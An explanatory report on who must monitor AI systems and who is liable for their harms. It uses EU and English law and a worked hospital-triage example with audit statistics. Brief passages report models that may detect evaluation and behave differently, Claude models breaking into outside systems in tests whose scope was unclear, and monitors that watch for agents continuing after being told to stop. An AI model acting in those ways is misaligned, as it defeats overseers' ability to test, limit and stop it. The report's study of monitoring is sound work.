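# Who must monitor an AI system, and who is liable when nobody did

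## The parties, the terms and an example

Liability for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of legal rules that decide who, if anyone, must compensate a person harmed by an AI system. Much of it is older law that lawyers now apply to software: negligence, which covers carelessness, and product liability, which covers defective goods. The European Union has added statutes specific to AI. In any such dispute, much depends on whether somebody was monitoring the system when it went wrong, and whether an investigator can work out what it did from the surviving records.

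*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases and counted 9,001 cases of harm involving AI between January 2016 and September 2026. About two thirds came from a monitor that gathers news reports. The companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that could be matched to securities filings in the United States.

### Developer, integrator, deployer

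A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. An AI system is the finished product that people use, and it contains a model. Often one company supplies the model and another supplies the system.

For example, a bank might want a chat assistant to answer customers' questions about fees. The developer is the company that trained the model. An integrator, such as a small software firm, pays for access to the model, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to the bank's price list and sells the result as a product. The bank is the deployer because it offers the assistant to its customers. The customer who types in a question had no part in building or deploying the assistant.

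Usually the model runs on the developer's own computers, and the integrator's product sends each question there over the internet and receives an answer. The developer can therefore replace the model overnight, and the assistant may behave differently the next morning even though neither the software firm nor the bank has changed anything. If the model is open-weight, however, anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training. The integrator can then run a copy on its own machines, and the developer can neither monitor nor change that copy.

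One company can also train the model, build the product and offer it to the public, as Google had done with Gemini when the chatbot told a student to die in November 2024.

Makers of single-purpose AI tended to work closely with the customer, and both could roughly foresee what might go wrong. Developers of general-purpose models often cannot foresee the final use, so *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) places them much further from the eventual harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which no party has all the relevant knowledge. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically able. The organisation that uses the product understands that setting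 best but may never have heard of the weaknesses. Faults are also harder to repair. A carmaker can trace and replace a bad batch of brakes, but AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that make this easy, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

Writers use the same words for different parties. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. So the lab is a model provider and the software firm is a system provider. A bank that commissioned its own assistant and ran it under its own name would also become a provider. The Act defines a "deployer" as an organisation or person using a system under its own authority, except for private use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accordingly treats the Act as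 having separate layers for model providers, system providers and deployers. Reed and colleagues, however, reserve "deployer" for the software firm and call the bank the "user". Allmendinger and colleagues found an even looser use in a public database, which listed hackers as deployers of the Meta system they had exploited.

English lawyers use another set of names. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a legal statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. Its terms appear in SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind any court, but lawyers expect judges to take notice of it.

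| Role | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues | UK taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | provider of a general-purpose AI model | developer | foundation model developer |
| Integrator | provider of an AI system, or "downstream provider" | deployer | application developer |
| Deployer | deployer | user | enterprise user |

### Specification, monitoring, logs and reconstruction

A specification is an advance statement of what a system is for, what it should do and what it must not do. The specification for the bank's assistant might require it to answer questions about fees from the current price list and pass anything about fraud to a member of staff. The nearest term in the AI Act is "intended purpose", which means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

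Monitoring means checking the system's behaviour in use, live or at intervals, to act on the findings. For example, a bank employee reads fifty conversations every Friday, compares the answers with the price list and sends the wrong ones to the software firm, which corrects the fault. If the employee only read and filed the conversations, the errors would continue.

A log is a record that the system makes automatically while it runs. Each time a customer asks something, the assistant stores the time, the question, the version of the model and the answer. It does this whether or not anybody opens the file, so a company can have complete logs and no monitoring. A company could also have monitoring without logs, for example if a supervisor watched the screen all day and stepped in whenever an answer looked wrong, but nobody kept a record.

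Reconstruction happens after the event. Six months on, a customer complains that the assistant promised a free transfer and the bank charged £25. An engineer pulls the stored conversation and asks the same version of the model the same question a dozen times. She then removes an outdated price list from the database and asks again, and the wrong answer disappears. The UK taskforce expects expert witnesses to do something similar, reviewing the prompts and running different scenarios to test how the AI reached its output, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

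The developer that could repair a fault may not have the records that would reveal it. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that logs of failures can stay with the deployer.

### Having to answer, being at fault, having to pay

In ordinary speech, "responsible" can mean several things, which this report separates. From here on, a party is responsible if it must answer for what happened and explain it, at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, and liable if it must pay.

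Reed and colleagues connect the first of these with control, writing that regulators hold people responsible for what they can control and expect them to be able to explain a failure. Allmendinger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on accountability, note that the effect of the explanation depends on whether those who receive it can impose consequences.

The bank's complaints manager owes the customer an explanation of the £25 charge even if nobody was careless. But if the software firm never tested the price list and the assistant gave wrong answers for a week, the firm would be at fault and still owe nothing if no customer acted on them, because carelessness alone is not negligence in English law. Negligence requires a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. The defendant must also have fallen below that standard of care, and the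 failure must have caused foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the taskforce's statement.

A party can also be liable without being personally at fault. Mills & Reeve report the taskforce's example of an NHS trust (a public hospital body in England) whose AI diagnostic tool is defective. The trust cannot avoid liability to the patient by blaming the developer, but it may then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act. The AI itself cannot be a defendant because it has no legal personality in English law.

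### Fault liability and strict liability

Under fault liability, an injured person wins only by proving that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, a well-known American test of reasonableness, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden was smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

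Suppose the software in an insulin pump miscalculates a dose, although the maker tested it as well as anyone reasonably could. Under fault liability, the patient bears the loss. In Europe, a person harmed despite someone else's due care generally bears the loss, according to *Strict Liability* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law. Under strict liability, the maker pays if the pump was defective. American law makes the same distinction, and Lawfare explains that an AI developer under strict liability may have to pay even after taking all due care. The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), still requires the patient to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and the maker is generally not liable if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect.

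Which regime covers an AI product depends on the country and the date. The EU directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. In the United Kingdom, strict liability rests on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The taskforce thinks pure software generally falls outside the Act, which concerns tangible goods. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, proposed extending the regime to software and AI systems. According to its *Product liability*, the consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and a final report is due late that year.

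The directive also introduces the manufacturer's control, which lasts while the maker can still update or alter a product after sale. A kettle leaves its maker's control when it leaves the factory, but a product stays within that control if its maker can still send it updates, as the Irish law firm Matheson explains in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Software that runs on its maker's own computers may never leave the maker's control.

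A presumption is a fact that the court takes as true unless the other side disproves it. For example, if a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires, the court presumes that the product was defective.

### The triage case

This example and its numbers are invented. A lab trains a general-purpose language model, a program that works with text and speech, and runs it on its own computers. A software firm builds a phone assistant that sends each call to the model over the internet. A hospital group uses the assistant to rate 1,000 calls a day as urgent or not. On a normal day, the assistant rates 10 urgent calls as not urgent, and those callers wait when they should not.

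Then the lab updates the model, and the number of missed urgent calls rises from 10 a day to 40. Nobody at the lab, the software firm or the hospital group is monitoring the ratings, though an audit of a sample of calls would have caught the change. A doctor notices the problem on day 60. One missed call in 50 ends in serious injury.

| | Missed per day | Missed in 60 days | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
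| Misses that were normal before the update | 10 | 600 | 12 |
| Extra misses after the update | 30 | 1,800 | 36 |
| All misses | 40 | 2,400 | 48 |

The update caused 36 of the injuries, and the other 12 would have happened anyway. Missed calls have risen from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, a fourfold increase that a busy switchboard could easily overlook.

Under the AI Act, the lab would be the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm the provider of the system, and the hospital group its deployer. Under the product liability directive, the software firm looks like the manufacturer and the model looks like a component, whose maker, the lab, can also be liable. In England, the hospital might have to answer its patients' claims first and pursue the lab and the software firm later.

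The obvious question is whether anyone was responsible for monitoring the system. The lab changed the model but cannot tell which callers were really ill. The software firm sold the product and may not have known that the model had changed. The hospital group had the patients and perhaps assumed that the software firm was checking. The English statement partly supports each side. In the taskforce's view, developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability where harm comes from unforeseeable or badly tested uses by others. Yet Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The taskforce also suggests that issuing software updates could help establish that an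 application developer owes a duty of care, which the law firm A&O Shearman lists among the findings some readers may find surprising.

Did anyone write down how many missed calls were acceptable? If nobody did, by what standard is 40 a failure and 10 normal? The case does not settle whether the assistant kept logs. If it did, do they show why it rated a particular call as not urgent, or only that it did? There are 48 injured patients, and their injuries don't show whether the update caused them. Can all of the patients claim, or 36, or none? How many of the injuries would monitoring have prevented? If two or three of the organisations are liable, how do they divide the compensation? If an engineer at the software firm had seen the misses rising in the first week and done nothing, would that be worse, legally or ethically, than never having looked?

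## Specification: the standard a system is judged against

In the triage case, whether 40 missed urgent calls a day is too many depends on what the assistant is supposed to do, and nobody has written that down. Suppose the hospital group asks a nurse to review fifty calls a week. In one, a man describes a headache that began yesterday, and the assistant rated his call as not urgent. If the hospital wants everyone with a new headache to speak to a doctor the same day, the rating is an error. If it only wants to catch strokes and similar emergencies, the rating may be right. Without a written standard, the nurse cannot tell whether to report the rating, and reviewing every call would not change that.

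The same problem arises with blame. If patients accuse an engineer of building a bad product, she can reply that the assistant does what she built it to do. To answer her, the patients need another standard for what the assistant should have done, either from her firm or from the law.

### Programs that a court can review

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, studied this problem for computer systems that approve loans, pick taxpayers for audit and grant visas. Computer scientists describe a program by its invariants, which are facts about its behaviour that hold for any input. For the triage assistant, one invariant might be that every call ends with one of two ratings. A specification, in this sense, is the set of invariants a program should have. It can be formal enough for a machine to check, or just a rough idea in the programmer's head.

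Programmers often build checks against the specification into the software. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition that should hold at that point and stops the program with an error message if it doesn't. Sometimes a programmer can go further and supply a machine-checkable proof that the program meets its specification on every input. Kroll and colleagues argue that designers should plan for these checks and proofs from the start, because testing a finished program can never cover everything it might do.

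Programmers also treat behaviour that departs from the specification as a bug and behaviour that follows it as a feature. By this standard, a program with no specification has no bugs. Kroll and colleagues think this approach fails when a program has to apply law or public policy, because nobody will give the programmer a complete specification. Legislators leave statutes vague because they cannot agree on details, cannot foresee every situation or want to find out what works. Courts settle the remaining questions when disputes arise. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise designers to make programs reviewable as well as compliant. The US diversity visa lottery, for example, should choose its winners at random, and the State Department should be able to show a court or a sceptical entrant that it does.

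Only part of this advice applies to the triage assistant. A programmer can prove properties of a lottery because "random" has a mathematical definition, but "urgent" has none. A trained model's rule for sorting calls also comes from data, sometimes in ways that no human can explain. Kroll and colleagues answer that choosing to deploy such a system is a design decision. But they don't advocate any particular liability regime, so they leave open who should pay when a program departs from its specification.

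### Four kinds of specification

A technical requirement is a condition that someone can test and mark as met or not met, such as "The assistant must answer within three rings." A program can easily check this on every call, but the check would not reveal the fault in the triage case, because the assistant still answers within three rings after the update.

The intended purpose under the EU AI Act is broader. For the software firm, it might be rating calls to a hospital switchboard by urgency. A provider cannot exclude awkward uses by describing the purpose narrowly. Article 3 of the Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, some callers will ask the assistant how many painkillers they can take, whatever its stated purpose. A statement of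 purpose identifies the uses that matter, but it need not specify how many errors are tolerable in them.

Developers of general-purpose models cannot list every purpose, and some publish rules of behaviour instead. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a Model Spec since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a small set of hard rules that no customer or user can override and a larger set of defaults that they can change. For example, a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, but should not help a user make a bomb. OpenAI wants the rules to be concrete enough that one person can write an answer and another can tell that it clearly follows or breaks them. It has also released test scenarios for measuring how well its models comply.

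Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on explaining why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explanations may guide a model better in situations nobody listed, but they are harder to use as a standard afterwards, because two people can accept the same reason and disagree about what follows from it. Neither company's document sets a limit on missed calls at a particular hospital, so the lab in the triage case could break the assistant with an update without violating any published rule of this kind.

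The narrowest specification is the instruction for a single task. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI system for a comprehensive report on market trends. The system launches several subordinate programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request is lawful and does not mention copying. On their reading of US law, it is too general to show that the user knew of the infringement, and the programs cannot be sued. Testers also leave gaps in their instructions. In cybersecurity tests where Claude models broke into real outside systems, Anthropic's prompts had not specified which systems were in scope. Under the Model Spec, a model given incomplete instructions should fill in details while limiting side effects, for instance by preferring reversible actions.

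### A specification for the triage assistant

The software firm and the hospital group could have agreed on something like this before the first call:

1. The assistant rates each call as urgent or not urgent. It gives no diagnosis and no advice on treatment.
2. A call is urgent if the caller's symptoms need a doctor's or nurse's attention within an hour. If staff disagree, the senior triage nurse decides.
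3. Over any seven days, the assistant may rate as not urgent at most 15 urgent calls per 1,000 calls received.
4. If the assistant cannot tell whether a call is urgent, it rates the call as urgent.
5. Nobody puts a new version of the model into service until it has met the limit in clause 3 on a stored set of past calls.

Clause 3 makes the fault detectable because 10 misses a day are within the limit and 40 are far above it. The limit applies over seven days because the daily count varies by chance. If misses scatter randomly around 10 a day, roughly one day in twenty will have more than 15 even when nothing has changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore a daily alarm. Over seven days, the limit is 105 misses, the normal total is 70, and the total two days after the update would be 130. Somebody still has to find and count the misses, using the definition in clause 2.

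Clause 5 could have stopped the update before it reached any patient, but it works only if the lab tells the software firm that a new version is coming.

The choice of number matters as much as having one. Suppose the specification requires at least 95% of ratings to be correct. If the assistant misses 40 in 1,000 calls and makes no other mistakes, 96% of its ratings are still correct. It would pass every day for 60 days, and all 36 extra serious injuries would have happened while it met the specification.

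### "No specs? No bugs" as a legal defence

Under Article 7 of the European Union's new product liability directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. So even if the software firm wrote nothing down, it cannot defend 40 misses a day by arguing that it never promised a particular miss rate.

The maker's documents are evidence in that test, because a court considers how the maker presented the product and what instructions it gave. The court also considers reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so. A triage assistant is arguably such a product, since it is meant to get ill people to a doctor in time.

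So clause 3 would not settle the matter even if the firm had written it and kept to it. Patients could argue that people who phone a hospital are entitled to expect fewer than 10 missed emergencies a day, and point to the 12 serious injuries the assistant's normal performance caused in 60 days. The firm would presumably answer that human triage misses emergencies too.

Some faults can be recognized without a specification. Kroll and colleagues recall the Therac-25, a radiation machine that was approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed it to give unsafe doses, and six accidents killed three people. Even if the maker had never written down a maximum dose, that would be no sensible defense. The directive makes such cases easier for the injured person, because the court presumes that a product was defective if an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable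 use caused the damage.

The triage fault is much less obvious because it shows only in the rate of missed calls. One missed call proves little, since the assistant missed some before the update too. Under Article 7, a product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one is or was on the market, so patients cannot win simply by showing that last month's version was better. A written limit on the rate would help them a great deal, because without one they need experts to argue about what rate is tolerable. Under fault liability, the absence of a limit might itself count against the firm, because a careful maker would presumably have decided how many emergencies the product could miss.

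### Whether a specification protects its author

British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that writing a specification and following it does not keep a firm safe. The Canadian province sued in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, after a ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Its claims include negligence and a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

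*British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the complaint also targets the Model Spec. The province objects that OpenAI advised ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" without asking users to clarify their intent. It adds that OpenAI introduced a "red line" against violence only in December 2025, about six months after flagging the shooter's account. The province thus treats the wording of the rules as a product flaw, and it can use their revision history to show what was missing at the time.

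OpenAI illustrates the same principle with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The rule requires the model to write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. This seems reasonable for tobacco but looks far worse in a dispute about a shooting, and OpenAI could not choose the case in which a court would read the rule.

The Model Spec is difficult for either side to rely on, though. OpenAI describes it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the present, and concedes that its models do not yet fully match it. To blame the rule for the harm, the province would have to show that ChatGPT was following it. If ChatGPT was not, the province could instead argue that OpenAI knew its models fell short and offered them anyway. The document also covers only the model, not when OpenAI's staff should call the police, which is central to the case. OpenAI had not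 answered the province's allegations when Tom's Hardware reported on the suit.

EU law protects makers who follow certain specifications, mostly ones set by others. A maker is not liable if it proves that the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. The maker of a component is also not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. If the software firm had told the model to rate a call as urgent only when the caller used the word "emergency", the lab might have a good defence, provided that a court accepted standing instructions to a model as instructions to its maker. In the triage case the defence looks weak, because the lab's model changed while the firm's instructions stayed the same. A clause in the contract between the firm and the hospital group would not help either, since the directive does not allow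 a contract to limit liability to the injured person.

### The incentive to stay vague

A cautious company lawyer might conclude from the British Columbia suit that the best specification is short and vague. If the software firm has promised "no more than 15", patients can show within days of the update that it broke its promise, which they couldn't do if it had promised only "high accuracy". Companies do have this incentive to be vague, especially in public documents that go further than the law requires.

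Vagueness in a specification is of limited use, however, because software cannot be vague in the way a statute can. Kroll and colleagues point out that any program encodes specific rules and locks in one interpretation for as long as it is in use. Even if the contract is vague, the assistant puts every call into one of two groups, so it draws a line somewhere. Kroll and colleagues warn lawmakers against leaving such choices to programmers, who may know little about the subject and are unlikely to answer for a result that affects everyone. The problem is worse with a trained model, because the programmer may not know where the line is.

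Vague public language doesn't keep a firm's internal documents out of court either. In the EU, a claimant who has made a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, though disclosure must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. An email in which an engineer calls 10 misses a day normal and 40 alarming would help the patients nearly as much as clause 3. If there is no such email, the firm has no reasoned limit of its own to offer, and the patients' experts can propose theirs unopposed.

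A written standard can also help a defendant. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, and they expect the method to work as both "a sword and a shield". A firm with a limit, a test before each update and a fallback for doubtful calls could cite them as evidence of care. Courts may not adopt the proposal.

OpenAI gives more practical reasons for writing a specification down. A public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and it gives research, legal and product staff a shared vocabulary. OpenAI also argues that ambiguity causes bigger problems as models grow more capable and act more independently. OpenAI is defending its own document, but its reasons also apply to the triage firm, whose engineers cannot test an update against "high accuracy".

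The likely compromise is that the software firm sets precise limits internally but describes them only vaguely to others. That would suit its lawyers but hurt the hospital group, whose nurses hear the calls and would not know what limits to check them against.

### When the specification is silent

A man phones the hospital because his neighbour has collapsed. Clause 2 refers to the caller's symptoms, and he has none, so the assistant rates the call as not urgent. Clause 4 does not help, because clause 2 as worded leaves no doubt to resolve.

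One remedy is to read the clause in light of its purpose. OpenAI takes this approach in its Model Spec, which opens with goals that should help resolve ambiguity in the rules that follow. Clause 2 exists to get ill people seen quickly, and the neighbour is ill. A human receptionist would put the call through without noticing that the rules had a gap. Whether a model would do the same depends on its training.

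If the specification does not say what the assistant should do, a court may have to decide afterwards. Kroll treats such disputes as normal, though expensive, in the abstract of the Microsoft talk *Accountable Algorithms*. Under the EU directive, the gap in clause 2 would hardly excuse the software firm, because people often phone hospitals on behalf of others, and the firm could easily have foreseen such calls.

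A call from a patient's own AI assistant, reading out measurements from a watch, is a harder case. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after it reaches the market, the court looks to the moment when that control ended. A firm that launched its product in 2027 and could still update it in 2030 could not rely on the argument that nobody expected such calls at launch, even if that was true.

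After the neighbour's case, the firm would presumably add a clause about people who call for someone else. Patients might argue that adding it was an admission that the old version was unsafe. The directive's rule about better versions weakens that argument, so the firm can add the clause without conceding the claim.

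## Monitoring: what it involves and who is able to do it

The triage specification limits missed calls, and somebody has to find the misses to enforce that limit. Who can find them depends on the kind of check and on how the lab supplies its model.

### Testing, approval and monitoring

Testing happens before a system, or a new version of it, goes into use. Clause 5 of the specification requires this kind of test, which would not catch a later change among the callers. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when the hospital group opens its phone line to another town where more callers have an accent that the model handles badly. In a label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when flu season brings more urgent calls.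 In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, perhaps because a new guideline says that a symptom that could once wait until morning now needs a doctor within the hour. Any of these could increase the number of misses even if the lab never changed the model.

Test results can also be a poor guide to behaviour in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, point out that a model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions. They also note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently at other times.

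The hospital group could instead have a nurse approve every rating, but at three minutes a call, 1,000 calls would take 50 hours of nursing a day, which leaves little reason to buy the assistant. Approval would prevent many individual misses, but it might not reveal the fault, because each nurse sees only her own calls. A nurse who checks 60 calls a shift would correct about one error every two shifts before the update and two or three per shift after it, and she might put the increase down to a bad day. Somebody would still have to do the monitoring by adding up the corrections from all the nurses and noticing the trend.

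Most monitoring draws on logs, but a log that nobody reads raises no alarm.

### Live checks, scans, audits and complaints

A live check runs while the system is working and can stop an output before it takes effect. In the triage case, a second program could read each transcript and pass the call to a nurse whenever the caller mentions chest pain and the assistant has rated the call not urgent. Such a check has to be fast, usually looks at one call at a time, and catches only the problems its designer anticipated.

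Slower programs can scan stored records afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies combine live monitoring with these later scans. Quick filters screen inputs and outputs, heavier classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and companies periodically review the logs for failures that the filters missed.

A scan can be simple. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 daily calls are urgent and that the assistant never rates a harmless call as urgent. Before the update it rates about 90 calls a day as urgent, and afterwards about 60. The daily figure varies by about 10 either way by chance, so a drop of 30 that lasts for days would stand out on a chart. The software firm could produce that chart without asking a nurse about any calls. A drop could also mean that fewer callers had urgent problems that week, so it should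 prompt someone to listen to calls.

In an audit, people re-examine a random sample of cases and compare their answers with the system's. An audit is expensive, but it can find errors that nobody predicted, because the reviewers judge each whole case instead of searching for a listed fault.

Complaints and incident reports come from users, staff and the people harmed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The share would probably be smaller in the triage case, because customers notice when a cloud service stops working, but a patient whom the assistant told to wait may never learn that it should have put her through. Complaints also come late, as the doctor's did on day 60, and they are a poor guide to rates, since nobody knows how many people had the same experience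 without reporting it. The public databases that collect such reports are voluntary and hard to combine, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

### What each party can see

According to *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), knowledge about a released model is spread among the hosts that run it, the firms that build applications on it, the users and the people affected. Hosts know which firms use the model, application firms know how people use their products, and the people affected know what happened to them. How much of this the developer learns depends on how it supplies the model.

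A developer that runs its own chat product has both sides of each conversation and knows which account it came from. Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as breaking the usage policy, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. It keeps feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-down button, for five years. But a user who follows bad medical advice and falls ill may never return to the chat to report it.

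In the triage case, the software firm reaches the model over an interface, so every call passes through the lab's computers. The lab might keep the text. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these can include the customer's prompts and the model's responses. It keeps them to enforce its usage policies, which a missed urgent call does not break. The transcript shows a worried caller and a polite answer, which is not something that software looking for fraud or weapons research is designed to flag. So the lab could store and scan all 2,400 missed calls and find nothing wrong.

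The lab may not have the text if another company hosts the model. In February 2025, a Microsoft employee told a customer that Microsoft's cloud stored prompts to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days and that OpenAI could not access them (Singh 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

Some customers, particularly banks and hospitals, want the developer to keep none of their data. Under OpenAI's zero data retention, approved customers can exclude their content from the abuse logs, and they become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Automated checks still run on each incoming request, but some misuse shows only across many requests, such as when an attacker splits a task between several accounts. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept its strongest models' prompts and outputs for 30 days, whichever cloud the customer uses, as its *Data retention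 practices for Covered Models* explains.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposed a different solution in August. The records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds, and OpenAI's software scans them for patterns. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* has since described a similar system, which stores records in the customer's cloud account, scans them automatically and sends any flags straight to the customer. While that system rolls out, eligible customers can temporarily use some of Anthropic's strongest models with zero retention,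 according to the company's *Covered Models*.

Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, such as cyberattacks, credential theft or, in OpenAI's case, an AI agent that continues after being told to stop. Neither company says its system detects wrong answers to health questions, such as those about headaches.

A customer may instead run a licensed copy of the model on its own machines, sometimes on a network with no connection to the internet. The developer then sees only what the customer sends. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could monitor such a site securely. But the developer still knows who its customer is and can send a warning. The model also changes only when the customer chooses to install a new version.

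The developer of an open-weight model usually does not know who is running it, and people can retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on. One workshop participant said that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". But somebody else may still be able to monitor the system. If the software firm ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would have every transcript and would know exactly when the model changed. If it rented space from a hosting company, the host could see the traffic too.

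| How the model reaches users | Developer | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat product | conversations, accounts, feedback | usually none involved | what its staff do with the answers |
| Access over an interface | text, often for a limited time; every model change | text and ratings; model changes if the developer announces them | patients and what happened to them |
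| Interface with no data retention | text only during processing, then at most an alert | as above, if it keeps its own records | as above |
| Copy on the customer's machines | the customer's identity and whatever it reports | text, ratings and every model change | as above |
| Open weights | public reports and its own tests | text, ratings, model changes and its own alterations | as above |

The hospital group's column hardly changes with the way the lab supplies the model. In every case, only the hospital is likely to learn that a caller whom the assistant told to wait had a stroke that night.

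### What each party can be asked to do

The lab cannot count missed emergencies, because it does not know which callers were ill. It can announce updates in advance, keep the old version running for a while and investigate when a customer reports a problem. It is also the only party that deals with every customer, so if three hospitals in different countries complain in the same week, it can connect the complaints and warn its other customers. With an open-weight model the lab can do less, but it can still publish known weaknesses and release a corrected version for those who want it.

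The software firm can test each new version on stored calls, run the live check for chest pain and chart the number of urgent ratings. It needs to know which version it is using. OpenAI offers many of its models in dated versions, so a firm that requests a specific dated version should know when it is switching to another. The firm also needs the hospital to tell it how patients fared.

The hospital group is the natural choice to follow up patients and audit calls because it has the nurses and the medical records. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) similarly assigns product developers to track drift in the algorithm and the stability of the system, and the organisations that adopt it to check that it is safe in their clinical workflow. It warns that data silos may hinder monitoring. They probably would in the triage case, because the recordings that the software firm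 needs are confidential medical information and the hospital's lawyers may be reluctant to hand them over.

Someone must also be able to act on what monitoring finds. The hospital group can send all calls back to human receptionists within the hour. The software firm can return to the older model if the lab still runs it, and only the lab can repair the new one. If an alarm reaches only the lab, callers may be left with the faulty assistant for days, even though the hospital group could have switched it off that morning. The experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted still considered it an open question who monitors and who can act on the findings. What a party can do also doesn't determine what the law requires of it.

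### An audit of 200 calls a day

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a statistical test. Hospitals should decide in advance how large a drop in performance matters and how often the test may raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. The paper covers predictive models, such as risk scores, but not language models. The idea also applies to the triage assistant, because its output is a simple rating that a nurse can mark right or wrong.

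Each day a program picks 200 of the 1,000 calls at random. Nurses listen to the recordings and rate the calls without seeing the assistant's ratings. A miss is a call that the nurse rates as urgent and the assistant did not. If the nurses find six or more misses, they raise an alarm.

If the assistant misses a share p of all calls, and misses are independent of one another, the chance of an alarm on a given day is

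P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of 200. The sum is the chance of finding five misses or fewer.

Before the update p is 1%, so the nurses expect two misses in their sample, and the alarm sounds falsely on about 1.6% of days, or once in two months. After the update p is 4% and they expect eight. The alarm sounds on 81% of days and has a 97% chance of sounding at least once in the first two days. If the hospital group had stopped using the assistant at the end of the second day, there would have been about 60 extra misses instead of 1,800.

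At three minutes a call, the audit takes 10 nurse-hours a day. If the lab announces its updates, the hospital could reduce that by auditing 200 calls a day in the week after each update and 50 a day otherwise. It could also set the alarm to sound at five misses, which would catch the fault on 90% of days but raise a false alarm about every 19 days instead of every 62.

The nurses' own errors matter more than the threshold. If they wrongly rate one in a hundred harmless calls as urgent, the audit counts about four misses a day in normal times instead of two, and the alarm sounds falsely on about one day in five. The hospital should therefore run the audit for a few weeks before setting the threshold, so that the threshold reflects how these nurses rate these calls. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such baselines and of good reference answers among the main gaps in current practice. Dolin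 and colleagues warn that the right answers are often late, expensive or never available. A nurse with a recording is a reasonable substitute, though she can't examine the patient.

### Rarer faults

If a different update had raised the misses from 10 a day to 11, the audit's alarm would have sounded on 2.4% of days instead of 1.6%, and nobody would have noticed the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the nurses would need to re-rate about 63,000 calls. That would take more than ten months at 200 calls a day, or two months if they re-rated every call. If one missed call in 50 ends in a serious injury, one extra miss a day would lead to about seven serious injuries a year.

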